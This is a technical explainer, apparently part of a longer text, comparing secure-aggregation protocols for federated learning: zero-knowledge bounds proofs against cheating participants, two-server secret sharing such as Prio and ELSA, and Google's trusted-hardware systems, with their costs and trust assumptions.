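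To prove that an update is within the L2 limit, the participant appends four numbers to it so that the squares of all the entries add up to exactly the limit squared. If the limit is 15, the total must be 225. The squares in the update (3, −4, 12) add up to 169, so the participant can append 6, 4, 2 and 0, whose squares add up to the missing 56. If an update exceeds the limit, its squares already add up to more than the required total, and appending more numbers cannot reduce that sum.

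To prove these equations together, a participant combines them with random weights into a single equation, which a false entry would satisfy only with negligible probability. It then proves this equation with Bulletproofs, a proof system that repeatedly folds the vectors to half their length. Doubling the size of the update therefore adds only one folding step to the proof, though it still doubles the participant's computation.

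For 1,000 participants and 262,144 entries, Bell and colleagues report 1,032 kilobytes of traffic per participant with an L∞ proof, compared with 1,030 for SecAgg+ without one.

Checking only a random sample of entries would save computation, but Bell and colleagues object that an attacker can damage a model by making one entry very large, and a check of 1% of the entries would miss that entry 99% of the time.

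### Tying the proof to what the server adds

A participant could prove that its committed update is within bounds but send the server a different update. To prevent this, participants also prove that the masked update contains the committed values.

A participant can still cheat by lying about its mask. Suppose it commits to the entry 5 and its agreed mask is 37, with arithmetic that wraps around at 100. It should send 42. Instead, it can send 92 and correctly prove that this is 5 plus a mask of 87. The server later subtracts the agreed mask, 37, so 55 enters the sum instead of 5.

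Proving that every mask came from the agreed seed would take far too much computation. In ACORN-detect, the simpler of two ACORN protocols with input validation, each participant instead commits to its total mask. After the server has recovered the sum of the masks, the participants jointly prove that their commitments add up to it. If one participant used a mask of 87 instead of 37, the totals differ by 50 and the server rejects the result. But it can't tell who cheated, so it has to abandon the round.

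Stopping a round when a bounds check fails protects the model from oversized updates, but it also lets a few dishonest participants block training. If 0.1% of the population is dishonest, a random group of 500 includes at least one dishonest participant in 39% of rounds. If 1% is dishonest, this rises to over 99% of rounds.

ACORN-robust can identify the cheaters and remove their updates. Two neighbours must commit to the same shared mask, so a mismatch exposes the dishonest one if the other is honest. Two dishonest neighbours can agree on a false mask, so participants commit to shares of their secrets before they learn who their neighbours are. The server then resolves inconsistencies over further rounds, and the number of rounds grows logarithmically with the group size.

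In *EIFFeL* (2021), each participant instead splits its update into shares for all the others, who check it together without seeing it. They can enforce any rule they can compute, not just size limits, and they exclude malformed updates from the sum. With 100 participants, 10% of whom send poisoned updates, *EIFFeL* reports the same accuracy on handwritten digits as without poisoning, at 2.4 seconds per training step. But traffic grows with the square of the group size, and reaches 94 megabytes per participant for 100 participants and updates of 10,000 entries.

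Armadillo, which Ma and colleagues presented in 2025, removes cheaters in three rounds. The table below compares it with the other protocols. The traffic figures are for 1,000 participants and 262,144 entries, and allow for 5% of participants being dishonest and 5% dropping out. The figures for EIFFeL and Armadillo are extrapolated from smaller tests.

| Protocol | Rounds | What drives a participant's traffic | Traffic per participant | When someone cheats |
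|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 4 | update length times the square of the group size | 240 GB | removes malformed updates |
| RoFL | 6 | commitments for every entry | over 51 MB | stops |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | update length | 1.03 MB | stops |
| ACORN-robust | typically 9 to 13 | update length, plus a part that grows slowly with the group | 1.35 MB | removes cheaters |
| Armadillo | 3 | update length, plus shares for a committee | about 8.5 MB | removes cheaters |

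ACORN-robust's traffic depends strongly on how many cheaters and dropouts it must tolerate. At one third of each, it rises to 14 megabytes.

The seven rounds for ACORN-detect include one that Ma and colleagues added as a correction. In the published version, a participant who commits to its mask and then drops out can't contribute to the joint proof, so the check fails even if everyone is honest. The extra round establishes who is still present before the server finalizes the list of participants.

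Ma and colleagues are inconsistent about EIFFeL. They list it as robust in their comparison table, but say in their discussion of related work that it doesn't guarantee an honest server the correct sum. Bell and colleagues list it as able to handle invalid inputs.

### How Armadillo removes cheaters

Armadillo uses key addition with a committee, as OPA and Willow do. Its tests used keys of 256 numbers and a committee of 512 participants.

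1. Each participant encrypts its update under a fresh key and splits the key into shares, one for each committee member. It sends the server the encrypted update, the encrypted shares, commitments to all of these secrets and the proofs.
2. The server drops everyone whose proofs fail and forwards the remaining shares. Each committee member checks its shares against the commitments and reports any that don't match.
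3. The server removes the participants whose shares were wrong and sends the committee one final list. Each member adds its shares for the people on the list and returns the total. The server adds the encrypted updates of the same people, rebuilds the sum of the keys and uses it to decrypt the total.

The proofs have to cover the key as well as the size of the update. In the earlier lattice example, participant 1 encrypted 3 under the key 13 and the server received a total of 939. If participant 1 gave the committee shares of 53 instead of 13, the server would compute 939 − 7·74 = 421 and get a sum of 4 instead of 7. Armadillo prevents this by having the participant make a single commitment to the key and prove that the same key was used to encrypt the update and to produce the shares.

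A participant can also cheat by manipulating the random error in the encryption. An error of 302 instead of 2 has the same effect as raising the input by 3, so participants must also prove that their errors are small.

Even a correct proof doesn't guarantee that every committee member received the right share, because the shares travel encrypted. Suppose a participant sends a good share to one member and a bad one to another. If each member ignored bad shares, they would add up different sets of keys. In the earlier example with secrets 5 and 7, the first holder's total was 17. If the second holder counted only its share of the secret 5, which was 11, the line through these two points would give 23, which is neither secret nor their sum.

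The complaints in the second round let the server put everyone on the same list. A committee member can't frame an honest participant, because a complaint must include the decrypted share and a proof that the decryption is correct.

A dishonest participant working with the server could use the complaint process to expose an honest participant's shares. It would copy the encrypted shares and submit them as its own. Because they wouldn't match the dishonest participant's commitments, honest members would complain and reveal the shares. Armadillo therefore binds each encrypted share to its sender, recipient and training round, so members can tell that a copy is invalid without decrypting it.

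Dishonest committee members can also return false totals. The server receives more totals than it needs, so it can find and correct the false ones, much as error-correcting codes repair a damaged file. With 512 members and the tested settings, the guarantees hold with up to 75 dishonest members and another 30 missing.

### What the proofs cost

Ma and colleagues timed a participant's work for an update of about 16,000 entries, using one thread on an Apple M4 processor:

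| Task | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Encrypting the update | 0.16 |
| Splitting the key and making commitments | 0.06 |
| Proving the L∞ limit on the update | 5.83 |
| Proving the L2 limit on the update | 2.06 |
| Proving that the encryption error is small | 6.23 |
| Proving that the ciphertext and shares are correct | 0.73 |
| Total | about 15 |

Hiding the update takes less than a quarter of a second, and proofs take almost all of the remaining time. In an earlier version of the paper, with a different processor and design details, masking took 4 milliseconds and the L∞ proof took 14 seconds. The server needs about 15 milliseconds to check each additional participant's proofs.

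Ma and colleagues estimate that Armadillo participants compute for about 1.6 times as long as ACORN-robust participants would. Armadillo still finishes sooner because it has fewer rounds. A protocol that tolerates 10% dropouts in total can lose about 3% in each of three rounds but only about 1% in each of nine, so with more rounds the server has to wait longer for slow phones in each one. In simulations with 1,000 participants, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341 seconds. The simulations used estimated computation times for ACORN-robust, which its designers never implemented. Most Armadillo participants are also needed only in the first round.

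This makes Armadillo's messages larger. Each entry uses 32 bytes, although in the tests it could take only 13 values, from −6 to 6. This coarse rounding leaves room for the sum of 5,000 updates. ACORN's traffic is much lower because it packs several entries into each encrypted number.

Bell and colleagues ran ACORN-detect in complete training tasks, including each participant's own training:

| Model | Seconds per round without proofs | With L∞ proofs |
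|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 19,000 weights | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Small image classifier, 62,000 weights | 0.9 | 18.3 |
| Larger image classifier, 273,000 weights | 20.9 | 96.6 |
| Text model, 818,000 weights | 285 | 510 |

The proofs added the most time to the largest model, nearly four minutes, but its relative slowdown was the smallest because training already took almost five minutes per round. These times come from a laptop, and a Pixel 6 Pro phone was about three times slower.

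The proofs become impractical for larger models. Ma and colleagues' timings grow almost in proportion to the length of the update. At that rate, a participant using one thread would need about 16 minutes for a million entries, an hour for four million and 11 days for a billion. The billion-entry update would take up 32 gigabytes. In Bell and colleagues' tests with 500 participants and 16-bit entries, the server ran out of memory while checking the proofs at about 524,000 entries.

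Ma and colleagues exclude large language models because they consider federated training of such models generally impractical. Training small adapters is less impractical. By the same extrapolation, the 65,536-entry adapter described earlier would take about a minute. A model with 64 such adapters would take a little over an hour per round, which might suit hospitals but not phones.

### The conflict with a malicious server

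Armadillo and ACORN-robust tolerate malicious participants, but they guarantee privacy only if the server follows the protocol. To remove a cheater, the ACORN-robust server recovers all of that participant's masks, so a malicious server could falsely accuse an honest participant and read its update. Ma and colleagues suggest making the server prove each accusation, which requires more communication. Armadillo has a similar weakness, because a server could forward a participant's shares with the wrong commitments and provoke complaints that reveal those shares.

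A server could also send participants different models. Armadillo has no pairwise masks to bind to the model, so Ma and colleagues propose that participants send the committee a hash of the model they received. The committee would then exclude from the sum anyone whose hash differs from the majority's, which would protect the update of a participant targeted by a gradient-suppression attack.

RoFL and ACORN-detect claim privacy even against a malicious server. Ma and colleagues argue that neither is provably secure in that setting, because the usual proof conflicts with input validation.

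The simulator in that proof first generates the masked updates, then chooses the random oracle's outputs so that the masks fit the sum. But with input validation, participants send commitments to their masks along with the masked updates.

In the earlier example, the simulator sent made-up messages of 12 and 45 for the first two participants. When the server declared participant 3 missing, those two participants' masks had to add up to 41. If the simulator had already committed to masks adding up to 60, it could still change the oracle's outputs, but the new masks would not match the commitments.

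In the current version of their paper, Ma and colleagues add an exception for equivocable commitments, which someone with a secret can open to different values. Pedersen commitments are equivocable. In the small example, 3 equals 2^8 after wrapping around at 23, and anyone who knows this can open the commitment 16 as either 5 or 7. Real participants don't know the secret, but a simulator that sets up G and H itself could know it.

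Bell and colleagues treat a malicious server as largely separate from input validation. Their argument follows the proof for SecAgg+, with a simulator that also produces fake zero-knowledge proofs, and they refer to the full version of *ACORN* (2022) for details. Ma and colleagues contradict this, saying that neither RoFL nor ACORN-detect came with a formal proof. The exception may well cover ACORN, since it uses Pedersen commitments, so the objection alone doesn't show that ACORN's claim is false.

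The objection concerns one way of proving security and isn't an attack. Ma and colleagues say it doesn't rule out protocols secure against malicious servers. They mention that participants could avoid the random oracle by secret-sharing their entire updates, but the committee would then receive far more data. Willow and WillowFold have security proofs for malicious servers, but their participants prove only that they know a key, so those protocols don't limit the updates.

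### Choosing a limit

The proofs work for any limit, but somebody has to choose it. The server can't read the limit mentioned earlier, the 90th percentile of honest update sizes, directly from hidden updates, so it would have to estimate the percentile from its own data or run a separate private count. The limit must also apply to the update after the participant multiplies it by their number of examples, because they could otherwise exaggerate that number. But this limit also restricts honest participants who have a lot of data, unless every participant gets the same weight.

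A valid proof shows that an update is small, not that it came from honest training, so the harmful updates described earlier that stay within the limit pass every check. Bell and colleagues report that in the tests in *RoFL*, size limits stopped many attacks, but attackers who contributed continuously could still plant backdoors affecting rare inputs.

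## Dividing trust between servers and hardware

Most of the protocols described so far use a single server, so the participants themselves have to hold the secrets that keep their updates hidden from it. Other designs rely on a second server run by a different organisation, or on a processor that can prove which program it is running.

### Splitting an update between servers

With two servers, a participant splits each entry of its update into two random shares that add up to the entry, and sends one to each server. Each server adds the shares it receives and publishes only its total. With the inputs 5, 11 and 20 and arithmetic that wraps around at 100, the shares might be:

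| | Input | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 5 | 62 | 43 |
| Participant 2 | 11 | 30 | 81 |
| Participant 3 | 20 | 94 | 26 |
| Sum | 36 | 86 | 50 |

The totals 86 and 50 add up to 136, which wraps around to 36. A single share, like a masked value, reveals nothing about the input. If a participant drops out before sending its shares, the servers leave it out of both totals and have no masks to recover.

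*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) developed this idea into a system for collecting statistics. It keeps inputs private if at least one server is honest, even if all the others collude with any number of participants, but the sum is correct only if every server is honest. Server B could announce 60 instead of 50, and nobody would notice that the sum was 10 too high. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh accept this risk because the servers are few and their administrators are known, so it may be possible to remove a faulty one by other means.

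### Checking an update that no server can see

Dishonest participants can still submit shares of an out-of-range value. Suppose each phone should report 0 or 1. A valid report x satisfies x·(x − 1) = 0, but the servers can't multiply shared numbers on their own, so the phone also has to supply shares of the product. A dishonest participant could report 3 and submit shares of 0 as the product, even though 3·2 = 6.

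To catch this, Prio represents the multiplications in a check as points on three polynomials. f passes through the left-hand factors, g passes through the right-hand factors, and h should equal f·g. The phone adds a random point to both f and g to hide the real factors. At the false multiplication, the cheater's h is 0 while f·g is 6, so the two polynomials differ and can agree at only a few points. The servers compare them at one random point from an enormous range and almost certainly find the difference.

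With five servers around the world, Prio processed private sums 5.7 times more slowly than a system without protection. Conventional zero-knowledge proofs made the servers 267 times slower. For a survey with 434 yes-or-no questions, each participant's computation took 26 milliseconds.

Rathee, Shen and colleagues designed *ELSA* (2023) for model updates, which are much longer. It uses two servers and limits each update's L2 norm. Participants secret-share every entry bit by bit, so an eight-bit entry can't exceed 255. To check the norm, the servers convert the bits into shares that they can add, then compute the sum of the squared entries.

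Each squaring uses up a secret random number. To square a hidden 7, for example, the servers might use shares of 3 and of its square, 9. They reveal the difference, 7 − 3 = 4, and compute shares of 9 + 2·4·3 + 4² = 49. In earlier systems, the servers generated these random numbers together, which was slow. In ELSA, each participant supplies the numbers for its own update, and the servers check that the numbers are consistent.

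Rathee and colleagues compared ELSA with Prio for 100 participants, each with 500,000 entries of 32 bits, using a limit on the size of each entry:

| | Prio | ELSA |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's time | over 67 s | 23 s |
| Sent by each participant | 262 MB | 258 MB |
| Servers' time | 218 s | 17 s |
| Sent by each server | 5 KB | 6.4 GB |

An unprotected update would take up 2 megabytes. Nearly all of ELSA's 258 megabytes are material for converting the bits. Participants with slow connections can leave this material to the servers, which then do more work. ELSA's time advantage is far larger over RoFL, the single-server system described earlier. With 48 participants and 818,000 entries, ELSA checked and added the updates in 18 seconds, while RoFL took 4,742 seconds with about the same total traffic.

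During the conversion, a malicious server could send a faulty message that changes the result only if a hidden bit is 1, so the final sum would reveal the bit. To prevent this, each participant computes in advance the messages that the servers should exchange about its update, and sends the servers a hash of them. If the actual messages don't match the hash, the honest server drops that update. This adds 7% to 25% to the running time.

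The protection covers only privacy. A malicious server can still falsify the sum or let oversized updates through. It can also exclude honest participants to isolate one update, so the honest server releases a sum only if enough participants contributed to it.

Protecting the result as well requires more communication and computation. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) uses three servers to add updates in which each participant sends only its largest entries. The system hides both the positions and the values of these entries, because the positions can also reveal private data. Checks against a malicious server multiply the traffic between servers by about 2.67 and the servers' running time by up to 3.67.

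### Malicious servers and participants together

In *PRoVEFL*, Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) aim to protect against malicious servers and participants at once, and to apply robust rules such as the trimmed mean and Krum to hidden updates. Two or more servers hold the pieces of a threshold decryption key, so one honest server can block decryption. Participants multiply their entries by a secret number r, which no single server knows, and then encrypt the result.

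Suppose r is 50 and two participants have the entries 7 and 4. The servers subtract one ciphertext from the other and jointly decrypt the result, 50 × (7 − 4) = 150. The sign shows which entry is larger, and that is enough for sorting. Participants also publish a commitment to each entry so the servers can check one another's results. If a check fails, the honest server stops cooperating.

The published design doesn't support its privacy claim. Its commitments have the form g^u and lack the random factor that hides the value in a Pedersen commitment. A 16-bit entry u has only 65,536 possible values, so anyone can find it by trying them all. The mask also hides less than the proof suggests, because the same r multiplies every value in a round. With r = 50, differences of 3 and 6 become 150 and 300, so the servers can see that one is twice the other. Kasyap and colleagues add a small random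 number to each masked value, but it must be smaller than the gaps between values to preserve their order.

Running time and traffic both depend heavily on the rule. With 200 participants and 100,000 entries, a size limit requires 5 megabytes of traffic, the trimmed mean 5.9 gigabytes and Krum 26 gigabytes. Kasyap and colleagues report that their system is up to ten times as fast as ELSA. But their figures for ELSA are identical to those Rathee and colleagues measured on different machines, so part of the difference may come from the hardware.

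### Who runs the second server?

Two servers offer no privacy if their operators pool the shares. Participants can't detect this, because the operators can exchange copies without changing the result. A thief who obtains the stored shares from both servers can also read every update.

Ma and colleagues argue that federated learning usually relies on a single server in practice. A company that ran two servers itself would have to isolate them from each other, which they consider rarely realistic. Using outside servers adds engineering work and operational risks.

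Experience with browser statistics shows that these obstacles can be overcome. Firefox's developers want to know, for example, when a website suddenly becomes slower, without learning who visits it. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) describes work on a two-server protocol based on Prio for this purpose. Jones and Geoghegan (2026), in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, report that Divvi Up, a service that uses the protocol, has processed over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years, at times over 450 million in a week.

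Jones and Geoghegan agree that finding an independent organisation to run the second server was the hardest part. Divvi Up, a service from the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, which also runs the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, solves this by running one server while the customer runs the other. Other organisations could offer the same service once the protocol is a settled standard, but *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Patton, Pitman and colleagues, 2026) was still a draft under revision in October 2026.

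These reports contain counts, sums and histograms, which are much smaller than model updates. Divvi Up's *A privacy respecting telemetry service* mentions a prototype that connects the service to Flower for training. Ma and colleagues' objection therefore still applies to large models, where the second organisation would have to handle gigabytes of traffic every round.

Whether two servers are safer than one depends on who could collude. In SecAgg, a dishonest server may need the help of hundreds of phones, but it might be able to simulate them. In a two-server system, it needs only the other server's help, but it can't easily fake that server if a well-known organisation runs it.

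### Hardware that proves what it runs

A trusted execution environment isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system and its administrators. The processor encrypts the program's memory. Participants can send encrypted updates to the program, which decrypts them, adds them up and releases only the sum.

Before sending anything, a participant needs evidence that the encryption key belongs to such a program. The processor provides this through attestation:

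1. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware to the application.
2. The processor signs this record together with the program's public key. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The participant's device checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of programs it accepts. If they match, it encrypts its data with the public key.

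A matching hash shows which program is running, but someone still has to check what the program does. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Google that allows this check. Google publishes the source code with build instructions, so anyone can compile it and compare the hash. It also records in a public log the programs that phones may accept. An independent non-profit organisation runs the log, and nobody can remove entries unnoticed. An auditor can therefore find every accepted program without examining individual phones.

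The phone's own check is still harder to verify. Google publishes its code, but the apps that include this code may be proprietary, so the earlier problem remains when the server operator also writes the participants' app.

Attestation also can't show whether the hardware is leaking information. In a side-channel attack, the machine's operator observes the program from outside, for example by timing it or tracking which parts of memory it uses. On the AMD processors in Google's system, the operator may also see whether a stored value has changed, because the same value at the same address always has the same encrypted form. If these patterns depend on secret data, they can reveal some of it even when the program runs exactly as published. Eichner and colleagues exclude side-channel and physical attacks from their guarantees.

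### Confidential federated computations

In Google's system, a program called the ledger holds the decryption keys inside trusted hardware. Each phone sends its encrypted upload with a policy that lists which programs may process the data and how often. One example policy allows one selection step followed by one differentially private sum with ε ≤ 1 and δ ≤ 10⁻¹⁵. The ledger releases keys only to attested programs listed in the policy.

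Without the limit on repeated use, an operator could run the same calculation many times and average out the noise. Restarting the ledger to erase its record of past uses doesn't help the operator, because this also erases the decryption key.

The aggregation program reads individual updates, so it can shorten oversized ones without requiring slow zero-knowledge proofs from participants. Because the program also adds all the noise, rather than each participant adding a share, one person's update keeps its full differential privacy guarantee even if the operator invented every other participant.

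All of this depends on the hardware. If the ledger's private key leaked, the operator could decrypt every upload it had stored under that key. If the noise leaked, the operator could subtract it. Keys expire after a set time, but the hardware has no trusted clock, so the operator could delay their expiry by reporting the wrong time.

Google first used this technology for statistics in Gboard. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in the Recorder app on Pixel phones. With the user's permission, the app uploads encrypted transcripts, and a language model inside the trusted hardware sorts them by topic. Google receives only noisy totals for each topic, with ε = 1 in the published example. A hardware failure here could expose complete transcripts.

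### Encryption inside trusted hardware

In May 2026, Google announced a system that reduces this risk by keeping individual contributions encrypted even inside the trusted hardware. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes its use for Android SafetyCore, a service that helps phones detect unwanted content. Developers want to know how often SafetyCore's warnings are correct without seeing what triggered them.

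As in Willow, each phone sends one lattice-encrypted message, and committees help decrypt only the total. Here the committees are small groups of phones, and the total includes noise for differential privacy. The server's part of the protocol runs inside trusted hardware, so phones can check that it uses the published code.

The layers fail in different ways:

| What fails | What the operator could learn |
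|---|---|
| The hardware's isolation | encrypted contributions, but no individual values |
| The committee, because too many members collude | nothing more, as long as the hardware protects the ciphertexts |
| Both | individual values |
| The noise, because it is missing or too small | a more exact total, which may reveal a rare value |
| The phone's software | anything the software can access |

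The first row assumes that the cryptographic protocol is secure against a malicious server, because an operator who breaks the hardware may also be able to change the program. Gascón and Raykova's announcement omits the committee sizes, the number of members who may collude, the value of ε and the running costs, so outsiders can't judge from it how much protection remains after one layer fails.

### What companies have documented about training

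The SafetyCore, Firefox and Recorder systems collect statistics and don't train models. They show that phones and browsers can take part in large-scale private aggregation, but their messages may be far smaller than a model update.

The evidence for training is older and less detailed. Gascón and Raykova state that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation protocols at scale, but that the need for phones to stay online through several rounds limited their use. Eichner and colleagues compare three large systems for federated learning and statistics:

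| System | How it protects updates | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier system | secure aggregation | much of the code, but not that the servers run it |
| Meta's Papaya | masks, which trusted hardware helps to remove | no external verification |
| Apple's system | encryption with new keys each round, aggregation in memory and differential privacy | neither the phone's code nor the server's is open source |

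The comparison shows that secure aggregation has moved beyond research prototypes. It doesn't list which models each system trained or how many colluding participants each system could tolerate, and phone owners can't use it to find out whether a particular training round protected their update.
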